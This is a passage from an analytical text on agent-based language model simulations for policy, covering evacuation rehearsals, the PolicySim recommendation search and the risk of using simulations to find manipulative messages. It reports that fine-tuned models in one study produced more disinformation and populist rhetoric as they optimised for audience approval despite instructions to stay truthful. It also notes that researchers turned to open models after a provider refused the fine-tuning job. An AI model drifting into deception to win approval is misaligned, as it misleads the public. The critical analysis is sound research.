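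In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past behaviour can be a poor guide to the effects of new policies, a point now known as the Lucas critique. People's choices depend partly on the rules they expect to face. If the government changes the rules, people change their expectations and plans, and the old relationship between policy and behaviour may no longer hold.

A simulation that perfectly reproduced a three-year basic income trial could still be wrong about a permanent programme. Monthly payments of $1,000 for three years total $36,000, so a person who spread the money evenly over 30 years could spend an extra $1,200 a year, ignoring interest. If the payments were permanent, that person could spend an extra $12,000 a year. Few people on low incomes plan this precisely, but someone might well leave a job for a permanent income and not for one that ends after three years.

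The calibration layer in the pandemic study has the same weakness. It assumes that the relationship between the agents' probabilities and people's movements in the first year still held from October 2021. By then, people might have responded differently to the same restrictions because they were vaccinated or tired of staying at home. Even if the agents' answers reflected this, a fixed α and β could distort them.

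Predictions may be more reliable for small policy changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) discusses the argument that past relationships remain useful when a policy change is so small that people take a long time to notice it. A slight increase in an existing charge might qualify, but a city's first congestion charge would not, because drivers would hear about it months in advance and could change their cars, jobs or homes in response.

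Publishing a forecast can also change what it forecasts. Suppose the charge would reduce traffic by 18 percent if the city published no prediction. But for every point of reduction that the city announces, drivers who expect clear roads return and cancel half a point:

actual reduction = 18 − 0.5 × published reduction.

If the city publishes 18 percent, the actual reduction is only 9 percent. A forecast of 12 percent would come true, since 18 − 0.5 × 12 = 12. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists for an election, provided voters' response changes continuously with the published figure. To find that forecast, the forecaster has to know how strongly people react to forecasts, which is hard to predict.

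Opinion can also move in the other direction, with news of a majority attracting more supporters. The German study allows for this by showing the agents the latest level of support in every round. In one run, an agent representing a 65-year-old woman with a low income noted that 73.1 percent of her state supported the ban and that this might influence her, though she lowered her own support that round. The figures may have contributed to the general rise, but the study didn't include a run without them, so their effect is unknown. If real people respond in this way, a sponsor who publishes a simulation showing majority support could help bring that majority about.

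### Whether agents that reason can adapt

Supporters of language model agents have a reasonable answer to Lucas. A fixed equation estimated from past traffic can't account for a new exemption for electric cars. An agent can read about the exemption and consider buying an electric car, even if the modeller never thought of that response. *LLM Economist* (2025) uses simulated citizens to search for better tax rates. The citizens vote periodically on who should set the taxes, and the paper argues that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve with the economy.

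Letting the rules evolve makes the simulation more flexible, but it doesn't show that the simulated citizens react to new rules as people would. An agent could respond sensibly to every tax and still work more, save less or move house less often than a real taxpayer.

The workplace result in the pandemic study is the most favourable evidence, though the doubtful baseline weakens it. Koaik and colleagues attribute the result to the model's understanding that a lockdown means working from home. They think routine matters more for homes, groceries and public transport, where the twin did badly. The agents don't remember the previous day, so they make each decision afresh, whereas real drivers may keep driving out of habit for weeks after a charge makes the bus a better choice.

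An agent also may not follow the reasoning it gives. In the poker experiments of *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents nearly always carried out the action they had decided on, but their decisions followed less reliably from their reasoning. They sometimes calculated their chances correctly and stated the right rule, then gave vague reasons for caution and went against the rule. The researchers could detect this error because poker has a known standard for each decision, but an official reading an agent's reasons for giving up its car has no similar standard to check them against.

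Agents may also weigh costs and benefits differently from people. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that they are less averse to losses than people and care less about future rewards. An agent might therefore pay a charge that a real driver would avoid, or decline a season ticket that pays for itself within a year. Depending on the policy, the two errors could partly cancel out or add up.

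Too little variation between agents can cause a similar problem. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) notes that agents in market simulations reproduce broad patterns but vary much less than people do. It argues that this need not matter if the overall pattern is right, but it can matter a great deal when predicting the effect of a new price. Suppose real drivers would give up driving at charges spread evenly from $1 to $9, while the agents would all do so between $4.50 and $5.50. A $5 charge would stop half of each group, but a $6 charge would stop 62.5 percent of the real drivers and all of the agents. A city that validated the simulation at $5 would find no error, but would then badly overestimate the effect of raising the charge to $6.

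*Bias Cascade* (2026) examines more generally why models with the relevant knowledge may still fail to reproduce what happens in real societies. It traces how a policy changes people's circumstances, how people act in response, and how those actions combine. Even if a model understands the circumstances as well as a person does, it may act differently, and these errors can carry through to the combined result. Better knowledge of congestion charges would not necessarily correct them.

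Simulated economies have rarely been tested on whether prices, wages and wealth respond to shocks as they do in a real economy. According to *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), earlier work showed believable individuals but didn't track money and resources closely enough to check this. Some "reasoning" agents can't adapt during the simulation. In the influenza study, the researchers generated the answers in advance for 96 demographic profiles, with extra versions for household influence and different public health messages, so an agent whose neighbours all start reporting symptoms still draws from the same stored answers.

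A convincing test would give agents the details of a real policy before it takes effect, record their predictions, and compare these with what people then do. It would also include a simple forecast based on similar policies elsewhere, to show whether the agents improve on it. None of the four main studies ran such a test. A city planning a congestion charge could do so at little extra cost, especially if it introduced the charge in stages. The first stage would provide the missing traffic data at a second price, and the simulation would then have to predict traffic in the next stage before that stage began.

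## An evacuation simulation that planners used

Emergency planners can't wait to see whether a simulation's prediction comes true, because a bomb threat at a full stadium may never happen and the plan for it has to exist beforehand. From May 2024 to August 2025, Yuxuan Li, Sauvik Das and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University worked with the emergency preparedness team of a medium-sized university on a simulation that they hoped would still be useful. In its final form, about 13,000 agents leave a graduation ceremony in a football stadium. The researchers treat it as a rehearsal rather than a forecast. Planners watch a simulated emergency unfold, argue about it and change their procedures.

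### Five versions in sixteen months

The researchers began with the team's biggest worries, rumours and misread announcements. In the first version, 100 agents played students on a social network, and GPT-4o wrote their reactions to a lockdown notice. An anxious student might see a restriction on leaving the dormitory as a violation of rights and post about it with outrage. The wording of the notice affected which agents obeyed it.

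The planners saw the results in October 2024 and didn't trust them. One objected to a message in capital letters because people have learned to associate them with spam. More seriously, nobody could check the simulation, because much of the conversation in a real emergency takes place in private chat groups or overseas. Another planner thought acting on such results could be dangerous and suggested starting with something less risky.

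They settled on the graduation ceremony, the largest gathering on campus. It happens every year, so the researchers could film the crowd as it left. The second version put 500 student agents, far too few, in an empty rectangle with an exit at each corner. In April 2025 the planners listed what else was missing: aisles and bottlenecks, people who get in each other's way, people with disabilities, the volunteers who direct the crowd, and the announcement the university would actually use.

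The third version had 3,000 students, the real layout, wheelchair users who could leave only by certain exits, and volunteer coordinators at eight fixed points. The planners began using this version to plan. One noticed that people were already colliding by the time they reached the volunteers at the bottom of the stadium, so he wanted to move the volunteers closer to the seats, where people decide which way to go. Another thought the simulation could help with training, and the team showed recordings of it to volunteers before the ceremony in May.

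The researchers then attended and filmed the ceremony. More than half of the crowd were relatives and friends, whom the simulation had left out. The worst congestion was around their seats, where graduates went to find them. The fourth version added these guests, which brought the total to nearly 13,000 agents, and it also added 50 coordinators. Agents in the same group exchanged messages, and then a language model chose each agent's destination from 12 options, four of which were exits. Fixed rules then moved the agents and slowed them in dense crowds.

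In June the planners compared this version with the recordings and their own experience. The agents gathered in familiar places, and an ordinary departure took about 20 minutes, as it does in reality. One planner said this gave the team "some baseline trust". In the fifth phase, in August, the researchers simulated severe weather and a bomb threat. They varied the announcements, the positions of the coordinators and the number of exits, and measured how long it took 80 percent of the agents to leave.

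### What changed at the university

Volunteer training changed first, when the recordings replaced static slides. The August runs led to further proposals to open an unused exit in the north-western corner, train coordinators to guide people far from a threat as well as those near it, and write separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. A planner also suggested an exit behind the stage, but the team dropped the idea when the simulated crowd left more slowly that way than through the north-western exit. The project informed procedures that the university adopted and assessments of whether other changes were feasible. Institutional constraints blocked a suggestion that local police take command during bomb threats.

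There is little evidence that any of this made people safer. No emergency occurred, and the researchers did not test the changes. The university's official report on the ceremony praised the simulation, but this shows only that the team valued it, not that an evacuation would go better. The researchers suggest that a more practical check would be whether volunteers who train with the simulation act differently in drills.

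Some of the simulated improvements may also come from a rule that agents near a coordinator normally walk a third faster, at 32 pixels per round instead of 24. A layout that puts coordinators near more agents will tend to empty the stadium sooner, even if the coordinators don't direct anyone to a better exit. The researchers meant this rule to represent the urgency people feel when someone in authority gives instructions. That effect may be realistic, but the simulation can't provide evidence for it because the rule assumes it.

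### From an ordinary day to an emergency

The first of the researchers' three lessons from the project is to begin with a scenario that people can verify. After the planners saw the simulation reproduce an ordinary departure, they were willing to use it to explore emergencies. This explains how they came to trust the simulation, but it doesn't show that the trust was justified.

Suppose 12,000 people leave through four exits, each of which lets through 150 people a minute. If the exits are full the whole time, the stadium empties in

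12,000 / (4 × 150) = 20 minutes,

and a fifth exit would cut this to 16. But the crowd might also take 20 minutes because families stop for photographs, while the exits could handle twice as many people. A fifth exit would then save almost no time on an ordinary day. In an emergency, with nobody stopping for photographs, four exits could empty the stadium in 10 minutes. Both explanations fit the 20 minutes that the planners recognised, but they give different answers about the new exit.

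*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally. A model that matches an overall pattern may forecast that pattern well enough under similar conditions but still be inadequate for designing an intervention. Better data on emergencies would help, but *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026), which simulates evacuations in disasters, explains that existing records show overall movements or what people said in surveys afterwards, not each decision as people made it.

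The planners had judged the fourth version by eye and by the total time. In *Model Capacity Frontier* (October 2026), Zhao, Li and Shirado measured the errors of new models of the ceremony. They used video from 2025 and 2026 to estimate people's positions in one part of the stadium every ten seconds for 25 minutes. They compared the models with these estimates on how many people were there, where they stood and which way they walked.

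They started with a conventional model, in which each agent waits for a while and then walks to the nearest exit. It emptied the area too fast. The number of people fell to half its peak after 7.8 minutes, compared with 11.3 and 11.8 minutes in the two real crowds. The model also predicted walking directions poorly. On an error scale from 0 for the right direction to 2 for the opposite one, the best of 512 settings scored 1.15, equivalent to every agent walking about 99 degrees off course.

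Zhao and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, choose the agents' destinations and let families coordinate. The best direction error fell to 0.82, or about 80 degrees. But the agents spread out over more exits, which reduced congestion, and the area emptied even faster. Jams at the exits had made the conventional model's timing partly right, but real families were delayed by meeting and taking photographs. A third model let groups agree on a place to gather and stay there for a while before leaving.

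| Change to the model | Number of people | Location | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a language model | +81 people | +0.91 m | −0.31 |
| Then adding gathering | −276 people | −1.18 m | +0.19 |
| Both changes together | −223 people | −0.45 m | −0.13 |

(Each figure is the median change in error over 16 settings, so the rows don't add up exactly. Negative figures are improvements.)

The final model improved on the conventional one in all three respects, but the test was fairly generous. Zhao and colleagues chose the gathering places partly from where people had gathered in the recordings, and ran the language model versions only once per setting. They plan an out-of-sample test on the 2027 ceremony. Even a good result there would not show that the model works for people running from a threat, because the people in the test would be leaving a celebration.

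### Learning from a simulation's mistakes

The second lesson is to show practitioners imperfect runs, because people often can't list everything they know until they see something wrong. Nobody on the team had mentioned mobility to the researchers until a planner saw all the agents moving smoothly at the same speed and asked about people who need a ramp. The researchers recommend asking "what's missing here?" rather than whether the simulation is correct. This method can still miss important things, since the planners' reviews had not led the researchers to add families, and only a visit to the real ceremony showed how much families mattered.

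The third lesson is to develop the simulation and the policy together. The researchers had expected to inform policy, but a planner told them that the team's policy was to protect life and that this would not change, though the procedure for doing it could. Seeing coordinators in the simulation prompted the planners to ask for different layouts, and their requests determined what the researchers built next. This took more than a year of close cooperation, which many public bodies could not manage. It also meant that the same people helped design the simulation and judged whether it was useful.

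### WhatIf

In the original project, the planners had to ask the researchers to run each new scenario. In *WhatIf* (2026), Li, Shirado and colleagues describe a tool that lets planners run scenarios themselves. It simulates 12,278 people at the ceremony, and most rounds take one or two seconds. Users can move coordinators, block exits, edit announcements or add a fire or a gunman. They can also return to an earlier moment and try something else, or click on an agent to read its reasons and question it. Because users can change the scenario in these ways, such a model could also help an attacker, as Luo, Arora and Guirado warn in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026).

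To keep the tool fast, the software calls a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, only when an agent's situation changes, for example when a threat appears nearby. Otherwise the agent follows fixed rules.

Five members of the same preparedness team tried WhatIf, including three who had taken part in the earlier interviews. Each followed a guided tornado exercise and then spent 45 minutes planning for an active shooter. Across these individual shooter sessions, they created 14 simulations and made 259 changes. They usually changed something, watched the result, looked for the cause and tried again. Three of the five later worked on the shooter scenario together.

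The most useful discovery came when a planner noticed that agents with disabilities who needed a ramp were crossing the whole stadium, because only one accessible exit was available. The team had not raised this problem in its tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency. The shooter scenario also led the team to debate whether to send any announcement during an attack.

The planners also found serious faults. Under fire, the agents gathered in orderly formations. One planner questioned them and found that they were trying to reach agreement within their groups before moving. Another noticed that the agents' answers were too similar, which made her doubt that 12,000 agents represented 12,000 different people.

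The average usability score was 70.7 out of 100, but individual scores ranged from 46.7 to 86.7. On seven-point scales, the planners rated the collaboration features at 6.1 and the features for understanding agents at 5.0. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the team would have found the ramp problem just as quickly with a map and a list of questions.

### When a rehearsal misleads

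Li and colleagues say that WhatIf does not produce calibrated forecasts and that users should not treat its results as forecasts. They argue that a simulation can still be useful if it reveals a weakness in a plan. The ramp is a good example, because anyone can confirm the problem by looking at the stadium's layout, and it would exist even if the agents behaved nothing like people.

Other lessons from a rehearsal depend on whether the agents are realistic. When agents stood in orderly groups near a gunman, one planner concluded that the simulation was wrong because she expected people to scatter. When agents ignored an announcement and headed for an exit near a fire, another planner was frustrated at first, then decided that his expectations had been biased. Either planner may have been right, but neither had data on what a real crowd would do. A planner who accepts a surprising result without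 such data may replace a correct belief with a false one.

Comparing plans also involves a forecast. The run that the three planners developed together had the fewest deaths and the most efficient evacuation, which suggests that their plan was better. But the number of deaths depends partly on assumptions about the gunman, including how long he stays in one place, for which Li and colleagues had no suitable data. Small changes in the text given to agents can also change the results. Ye (2026) found in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that such a change shifted cooperation in a simple game by 76 percentage points with one model but only 1 point with another. Before choosing a plan, a team would need to check that the plan still performs best when the prompts and assumptions change.

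A vivid scenario can make these weaknesses easy to forget. The WhatIf study found that stories about particular agents would persuade colleagues more than statistics. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Synthetic Persona Needs Explicit Grounding and Standardized Reporting*, warn against treating such stories as evidence of realism. One agent ran towards the gunman to find a friend, and the planner who questioned it came to understand its choice, but a language model can write an equally understandable reason for running away.

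The training recordings are the clearest case of the simulation being used as a forecast, because the planner who proposed them wanted volunteers to see "where you can expect people". The recordings came from before the researchers added families, so they left out more than half of the crowd and the cause of the worst congestion. The 2025 ceremony passed without an emergency, so nobody found out whether the recordings would have led volunteers to watch the wrong places.

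## Searching for the intervention that moves a simulated public

The emergency planners who tried WhatIf chose every change to their simulated stadium themselves. An algorithm can make those choices instead. It tries one intervention after another, records which ones raise a chosen score, and uses the record to decide what to try next. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated social network. The "policy" in the title is a platform's rule for deciding who sees which posts. Platforms usually learn what a new rule does by trying it on some of their users, and Huang and colleagues want them to find the harmful effects before they do that. A city could run a similar search over leaflets or exemptions for its congestion charge.

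### From tweets to agents

The agents represent 924 Twitter users from a dataset that other researchers collected in 2020. Huang and colleagues chose people who posted about politics and took up to 20 posts from each. A language model used the posts and account details to write a persona for each user, covering their likely identity, interests, posting style and way of interacting with others. In each round, an agent sees recommended posts and sometimes a news item, along with its memories of earlier rounds. It can then post, reply, share, like, dislike, follow, unfollow or do nothing. The network begins with only 302 follow links, so at least 320 users start with no connection to anyone else in it.

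Most simulations rely on the persona alone to make a model act like a particular person. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to reproduce real users' responses to events. They then trained it on pairs of responses to the same event, one from the real user and one generated by the model before fine-tuning, to make the real response more probable.

The trained agents chose the same kind of action as the real user 65.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.6 percent for the untrained model and 36.1 percent for random choice. Their posts were also more like the users' own, with a similarity score of 58 out of 100, up from 48. But such training can improve the style of a post more than its substance. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's replies online. The wording came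 closer to the real replies in both English and German, but the meaning clearly came closer only in English. In Luxembourgish, the meaning moved further away.

A platform needs to know how users react when it changes what they see, and none of these scores measures that. Realistic answers are weak evidence that a simulation predicts those reactions correctly. In the climate study by Li and Ji, the correlation across countries between errors in predicting people's answers and errors in predicting treatment effects was only 0.10.

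Huang and colleagues did look at how the whole network reacted to news. After headlines about the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, the network's average support for anti-abortion laws fell quickly and then gradually rose. They describe this as the expected course of public opinion but don't compare it with polls.

### What the algorithm achieved

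PolicySim searches with a contextual bandit, an algorithm named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit." A gambler at a row of slot machines has to divide the coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In PolicySim, each machine corresponds to a possible intervention, such as showing a certain post to a certain user. The software predicts the reward for each intervention, adds a bonus where the prediction may be too low, and picks those with the highest totals. It then updates its predictions from the agents' reactions.

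Huang and colleagues pursued two goals in separate experiments. One was to bring simulated users who disagreed about anti-abortion laws into contact without provoking abuse. A recommendation scored higher if the two users' stances were far apart and the recipient responded actively, and lower if the response was toxic. The other goal was to contain a piece of misinformation that a fifth of the users posted at the start, which the software tried to do by controlling how widely each user's posts appeared.

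The table compares PolicySim with the original platform and two simpler bandits. Stance runs from −1 (against anti-abortion laws) to 1 (in favour), and spread is the standard deviation of stance.

| Method | Interactions across views | Toxicity | Average stance | Spread of stances | Misinformation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | 4% | 0.056 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 40% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 14% | 0.043 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 26% |
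| UCB | 50% | 0.063 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 30% |
| PolicySim | 56% | 0.039 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 24% |

PolicySim did best on both goals, but its lead on misinformation was only two points and the results include no margin of error. In Huang and colleagues' own figures, the spread of stances rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.48, although they write that PolicySim reduced it.

The change in average stance is more troubling. The average moved from almost exactly neutral to 0.38 in favour of anti-abortion laws, nearly a fifth of the scale, although the reward depended only on how far apart two users were and how they interacted. Huang and colleagues report the shift without discussing it. If the agents were accurate, a platform that adopted these recommendations to encourage dialogue would also have pushed its users towards one side of the abortion debate. If they weren't, the shift may come from a fault in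 the model, and so could the improvements. The researchers scored the algorithm in the same simulator they had trained it in, and tested no intervention on real users.

### Changing the objective

In general terms, the algorithm looks for the intervention rule R that gives the highest expected value of

ρ(S),

where S is the state of the simulated platform and ρ is a formula that scores it. Whoever runs the search supplies ρ. A formula that gives a higher score when stances are closer together makes it a search for ways to reduce polarisation. One that gives a higher score when the average stance rises makes it a search for ways to win support for the sponsor's position. The agents and the learning method can stay the same.

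This is a clear case of dual use, meaning that the same tool can be used for good or harm. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026) simulates users to study both manipulation and its mitigation. *POSIM* (2026) describes a platform for the "governance" of public opinion that turns a decision-maker's intentions into interventions in the simulation. Users can return to a saved moment and try something else, as in WhatIf.

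The objective also affects which messages a search finds. A misleading leaflet should score badly if the city rewards leaflets for helping residents answer factual questions about the charge, but it may score highest if the city rewards support for the charge.

### Persuasion, policy design and manipulation

*Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a form of power, a way to get people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion, but philosophers disagree about how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts by whether they see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

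The most useful account of manipulation for judging public messages treats it as trickery. In Noggle's earlier version of this account, a manipulator tries to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. People may end up with a false belief, feel an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or pay too much attention to something that hardly matters. Persuasion, by contrast, means offering people what the speaker considers good reasons. Policymakers can also legitimately change what people do by openly changing their options. A congestion charge makes driving more expensive whether or not drivers agree with it, but it needn't mislead anyone.

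Suppose a benefits agency uses a simulation to find the clearest letter telling people that they qualify for a payment. The letter isn't manipulative, even if the agency compared 100 drafts to find it, because it helps people see a reason they already had to apply. But it could be manipulative if it left out that claiming the payment would reduce another benefit. According to the encyclopedia, someone can manipulate people even with accurate information by choosing what to include.

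A government might instead search for the form of a new tax that the fewest people would notice. The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed testing for manipulation by asking whether an interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the presumed will of the people affected. If the government hides the tax because people would object to it, the answer to both questions is yes. The concealment is what makes this manipulative, since the government could have raised the same money openly. A tax that people overlook because shops include it in their prices for convenience is a harder case. Taxpayers may be just as unaware of it, but nobody designed it to escape their attention.

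A message can also appeal to a group's fears without being manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking can frighten people, but the danger is real and justifies the fear. Suppose instead that a simulation shows that older suburban residents worry about crime, and the city tells them, without evidence, that the congestion charge will keep criminals out. This would be manipulation, even if every resident knew the city was trying to influence them, because it tries to win their support through a fear that the facts don't justify. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, but that definition fits the tax better than it fits this message.

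An algorithm may pick the message about crime even if nobody planned to frighten people. The encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which software tries out content and keeps whatever wins votes for a candidate. Some philosophers would say this isn't manipulation, because manipulation requires intent. Michael Klenk argues that someone can manipulate people just by disregarding whether an influence shows them good reasons. On his view, a sponsor who scores messages only on the support they produce and sends out the winner could be manipulating the public through negligence.

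An experiment with simulated voters shows how this could happen. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had small language models write campaign statements based on the biographies of real candidates. An audience of 20 agents chose between pairs of statements, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. A trained model based on Llama won 54.9 percent of contests against its untrained version. Disinformation appeared in 6.4 percent of its statements, up from 5.1 percent before training, and populist rhetoric in 25.0 percent, up from 23.0 percent, even though its instructions were to stay truthful. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of agents that had only demographic profiles, populist rhetoric rose again but disinformation on average did not.

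### Why the best of 100 leaflets disappoints

A search can also find messages that work only in the simulation. Suppose the city generates 100 leaflets about the congestion charge. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Their true effects on support average a gain of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The simulator's estimate for each leaflet is unbiased but has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points.

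Each leaflet's score is its real effect plus an error, so the standard deviation of the scores is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 points. If everything follows a bell curve, the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean:

1 + 2.51 × 2.24 ≈ 6.6 points.

But real differences between leaflets account for only a fifth of the variance in the scores, because 1² / (1² + 2²) = 1/5. The other four fifths is error. On average, therefore, only a fifth of the winner's lead over the typical leaflet is real:

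1 + (6.6 − 1) / 5 ≈ 2.1 points.

If 45 percent of residents supported the charge beforehand, the city would expect the winning leaflet to raise support to 51.6 percent, a majority. Support would actually rise to 47.1 percent.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this disappointment is a general result of choosing the option with the highest estimate. Even when the estimates are right on average, the winner tends to be overrated, because an error in an option's favour helps it win. They recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with a stronger pull on less reliable estimates. Dividing by five in the example does this and gives the city a realistic forecast, but it doesn't help the city find a better leaflet, because the order of the scores stays the same. As with the halved leaflet effects earlier, only trials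 with real people can show how large the correction should be.

A larger search makes the problem worse. With 10,000 leaflets instead of 100, the winner's average score would rise by 3.0 points, to 9.6, but its real effect would rise by only 0.6, to 2.7.

The errors in this example are random, so they can't be predicted from the leaflets. Real simulators also make consistent mistakes, and an algorithm that learns from its results can find interventions that trigger these mistakes and keep choosing similar ones. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes how two agents with identical personas can turn into different people depending on the intervention they see, because the model fills in details that the persona leaves out. For example, a leaflet about faster buses might make the model assume that a resident already takes the bus. Support would then rise in the simulation because the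 leaflet had changed who the resident was, without persuading anyone. The paper detects the problem by asking agents about characteristics that an intervention can't affect, and reduces it by stating more of these characteristics in the persona.

Simulated people may also be easier to learn from than real ones. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), simulated participants edited text in an exaggerated way, which made it easier for an algorithm to infer their preferences. The experiment with human participants contradicted the simulation's results.

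A search for persuasive messages depends above all on telling strong ones from weak ones. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using data from 391 people in the United Kingdom. Participants gave their views on basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs before and after reading three Reddit comments on each subject. Six models then simulated each participant, and none could rank the comments by how convincing people found them. GPT-4 did much better in the 70-experiment study, but those experiments covered many subjects, whereas these models had to rank comments on a single subject, as a city would with leaflets about one charge. People also often disagreed about which comment was the most convincing.

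The models changed stance more often than people did, but by less. Five of the six showed no overall lean in their final stances, but only when Pohl and colleagues told them each person's real initial view. Without that information, all six failed. This is a problem for simulations with many rounds, such as PolicySim, in which a model infers the agents' initial stances. Even a simulation that starts from real opinions has to start each later round from its own results, so it can move steadily further from the public it represents. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift".

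### Failed policies and effective manipulation

A more accurate simulator would give better estimates of the leaflets' effects and would also help the search find more persuasive leaflets. The table repeats the example with smaller errors.

| Standard deviation of errors | Winner's score | Winner's real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 0.5 points | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |
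| No error | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

With the inaccurate simulator, the main danger is a failed policy. The city spends money on a leaflet that doesn't work, or introduces the charge in the mistaken belief that a majority will accept it. With the accurate one, the city knows roughly what effect its leaflet or charge will have, but a sponsor can also learn how well a misleading message will work. Validation therefore reduces the risk of failed policies but can increase the risk that the public is misled.

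Many studies have found simulations that exaggerate effects or misjudge behaviour. So far, there is much weaker evidence that a search among agents can produce messages that move real people. El and Zou showed 925 pairs of product descriptions to human judges, who preferred the trained model's version 56.2 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for the simulated customers. El and Zou didn't repeat this test with the campaign statements, and they asked the judges which description would make them more likely to buy the product rather than measuring actual purchases.

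A simulator's inaccuracy offers only limited protection against manipulation, because a sponsor can use the simulator to draw up a shortlist and then test that on people. A trial needs about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point effect at the usual significance level. Testing all 100 leaflets against a control group would therefore take nearly a million people, while testing the simulator's top five would take about 59,000. Even with the less accurate simulator, the leaflet that did best in the five-leaflet trial would have a real effect of about 2.8 points on average, compared with 2.0 points if the sponsor had picked the five at random.

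### Small effects and cheap searches

Sceptics can reply that there is little power here to misuse, because real people are hard to persuade. Participants in Pohl and colleagues' study kept their views more often than the models did, and their overall distribution of opinion changed little after they read the comments. The encyclopedia cites a large review of evidence by Michael Phillips, who concluded that critics of advertising vastly overestimate its influence on consumers. In politics, the other side can also send out leaflets, which may cancel out much of the effect.

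Governments already test letters and advertisements on people, so they don't need simulations to find out what works. Tests on people are also more trustworthy. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) concludes that a comparison of two messages is correct by design when people respond to them, but that when a language model responds, the comparison is correct only if certain assumptions hold. Those assumptions are hardest to justify where simulations promise the greatest benefit.

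This is a good argument against fears of mass mind control, but small effects can still decide a close vote. If a fifth of voters read the 2.8-point leaflet, overall support rises by almost 0.6 points, enough to turn a 49.5 to 50.5 percent defeat into a narrow win. We also can't learn much from persuasion studies about policies such as the hidden tax, which succeeds if people don't notice it and doesn't have to change anyone's mind.

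Cost is the clearest difference between simulations and the tests governments already run. Most campaigns can't afford a trial with a million people, so they test a few messages that their staff consider promising. A simulation lets them try thousands of messages, including some that no adviser would have suggested, and write separate versions for many small groups. Model providers can block some of this work. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune an OpenAI model on their election material, the company's service rejected the job on safety grounds. They ran their main experiments on open models, which anyone can download and train.

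Simulations also make it easier to keep a search secret. People who receive a test message can complain about it, keep a copy or show it to a journalist, but language model agents can't. An agency that tests a false claim about crime on real people therefore risks exposure before its campaign begins. Some institutions that want such simulations have reason to value secrecy. The Intercept (2025) reported on a wish list in which US Special Operations Command asked for "comprehensive models of entire societies" on which planners could test influence campaigns. The list doesn't show that the military has such models or that they would work.

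The difference in consent is less clear-cut. Volunteers in a survey experiment agree to take part, but governments often test different versions of a letter without asking the people who receive it. Those people at least get a real letter and can object to it. Huang and colleagues built their agents from the accounts of real Twitter users and don't describe asking them for permission. A user could therefore help a platform learn how to influence people like them without knowing about the experiment.

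## Companies selling simulated voters and citizens to campaigns and ministries

In one of the clearest documented cases of a government using simulated citizens, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, built its own persona tool, Echo, instead of buying one from a company. *Before It Goes Public*, which GovTech published in September 2026, describes how public officers use AI personas to look for blind spots in a message before citizens see it. Its example is a British poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home. The poster showed women home-schooling, cleaning and looking after children while the only man relaxed on a sofa, and the public saw a message about gender roles instead of one about health.

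For this use, the personas don't need to predict what share of real citizens would notice a problem. If one of them objects to the man on the sofa, an officer can look at the poster and see the problem, just as the emergency planners could confirm that their stadium had too few accessible exits.

Companies that sell simulated populations usually offer percentages, which a ministry or party can't check just by looking at them. Simile, Gallup's partner, is one of these companies. Two others, Electric Twin and Aaru, make striking claims about accuracy, but there is much less public evidence that governments or parties rely on either company.

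### What Electric Twin's 96 percent measures

Electric Twin combines survey data with language models to produce what it calls synthetic audiences. Its founders, Ben Warner and Alex Cooper, met during the government's pandemic response. Warner was Boris Johnson's chief adviser on digital and data, and Cooper ran mass testing for Covid-19 at the Department of Health. The company raised £10 million in early 2026, according to UKTN's *AI startup building 'synthetic audiences' to model human thought raises £10m* (2026). Government Transformation's interview with Warner, *Permission to go*, gives the models' accuracy as 96 percent, without explaining what that figure measures, and describes them as 100,000 times faster than traditional surveys.

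Two competitors, neuroflash and Artificial Societies, report that Electric Twin scored 95.5 percent in its own tests on 1-MAE, or one minus the mean absolute error. This is presumably the source of the rounded figure. If the company averages the error over each question's answer options, as pollsters often do, a high score is easier to get than it sounds. In this invented example, a city asks residents about its congestion charge.

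| Answer | Residents | Simulation | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Support | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Oppose | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Strongly oppose | 15% | 9% | 20% |
| Average error | | 4.4 points | 6.0 points |
| 1-MAE | | 95.6% | 94.0% |

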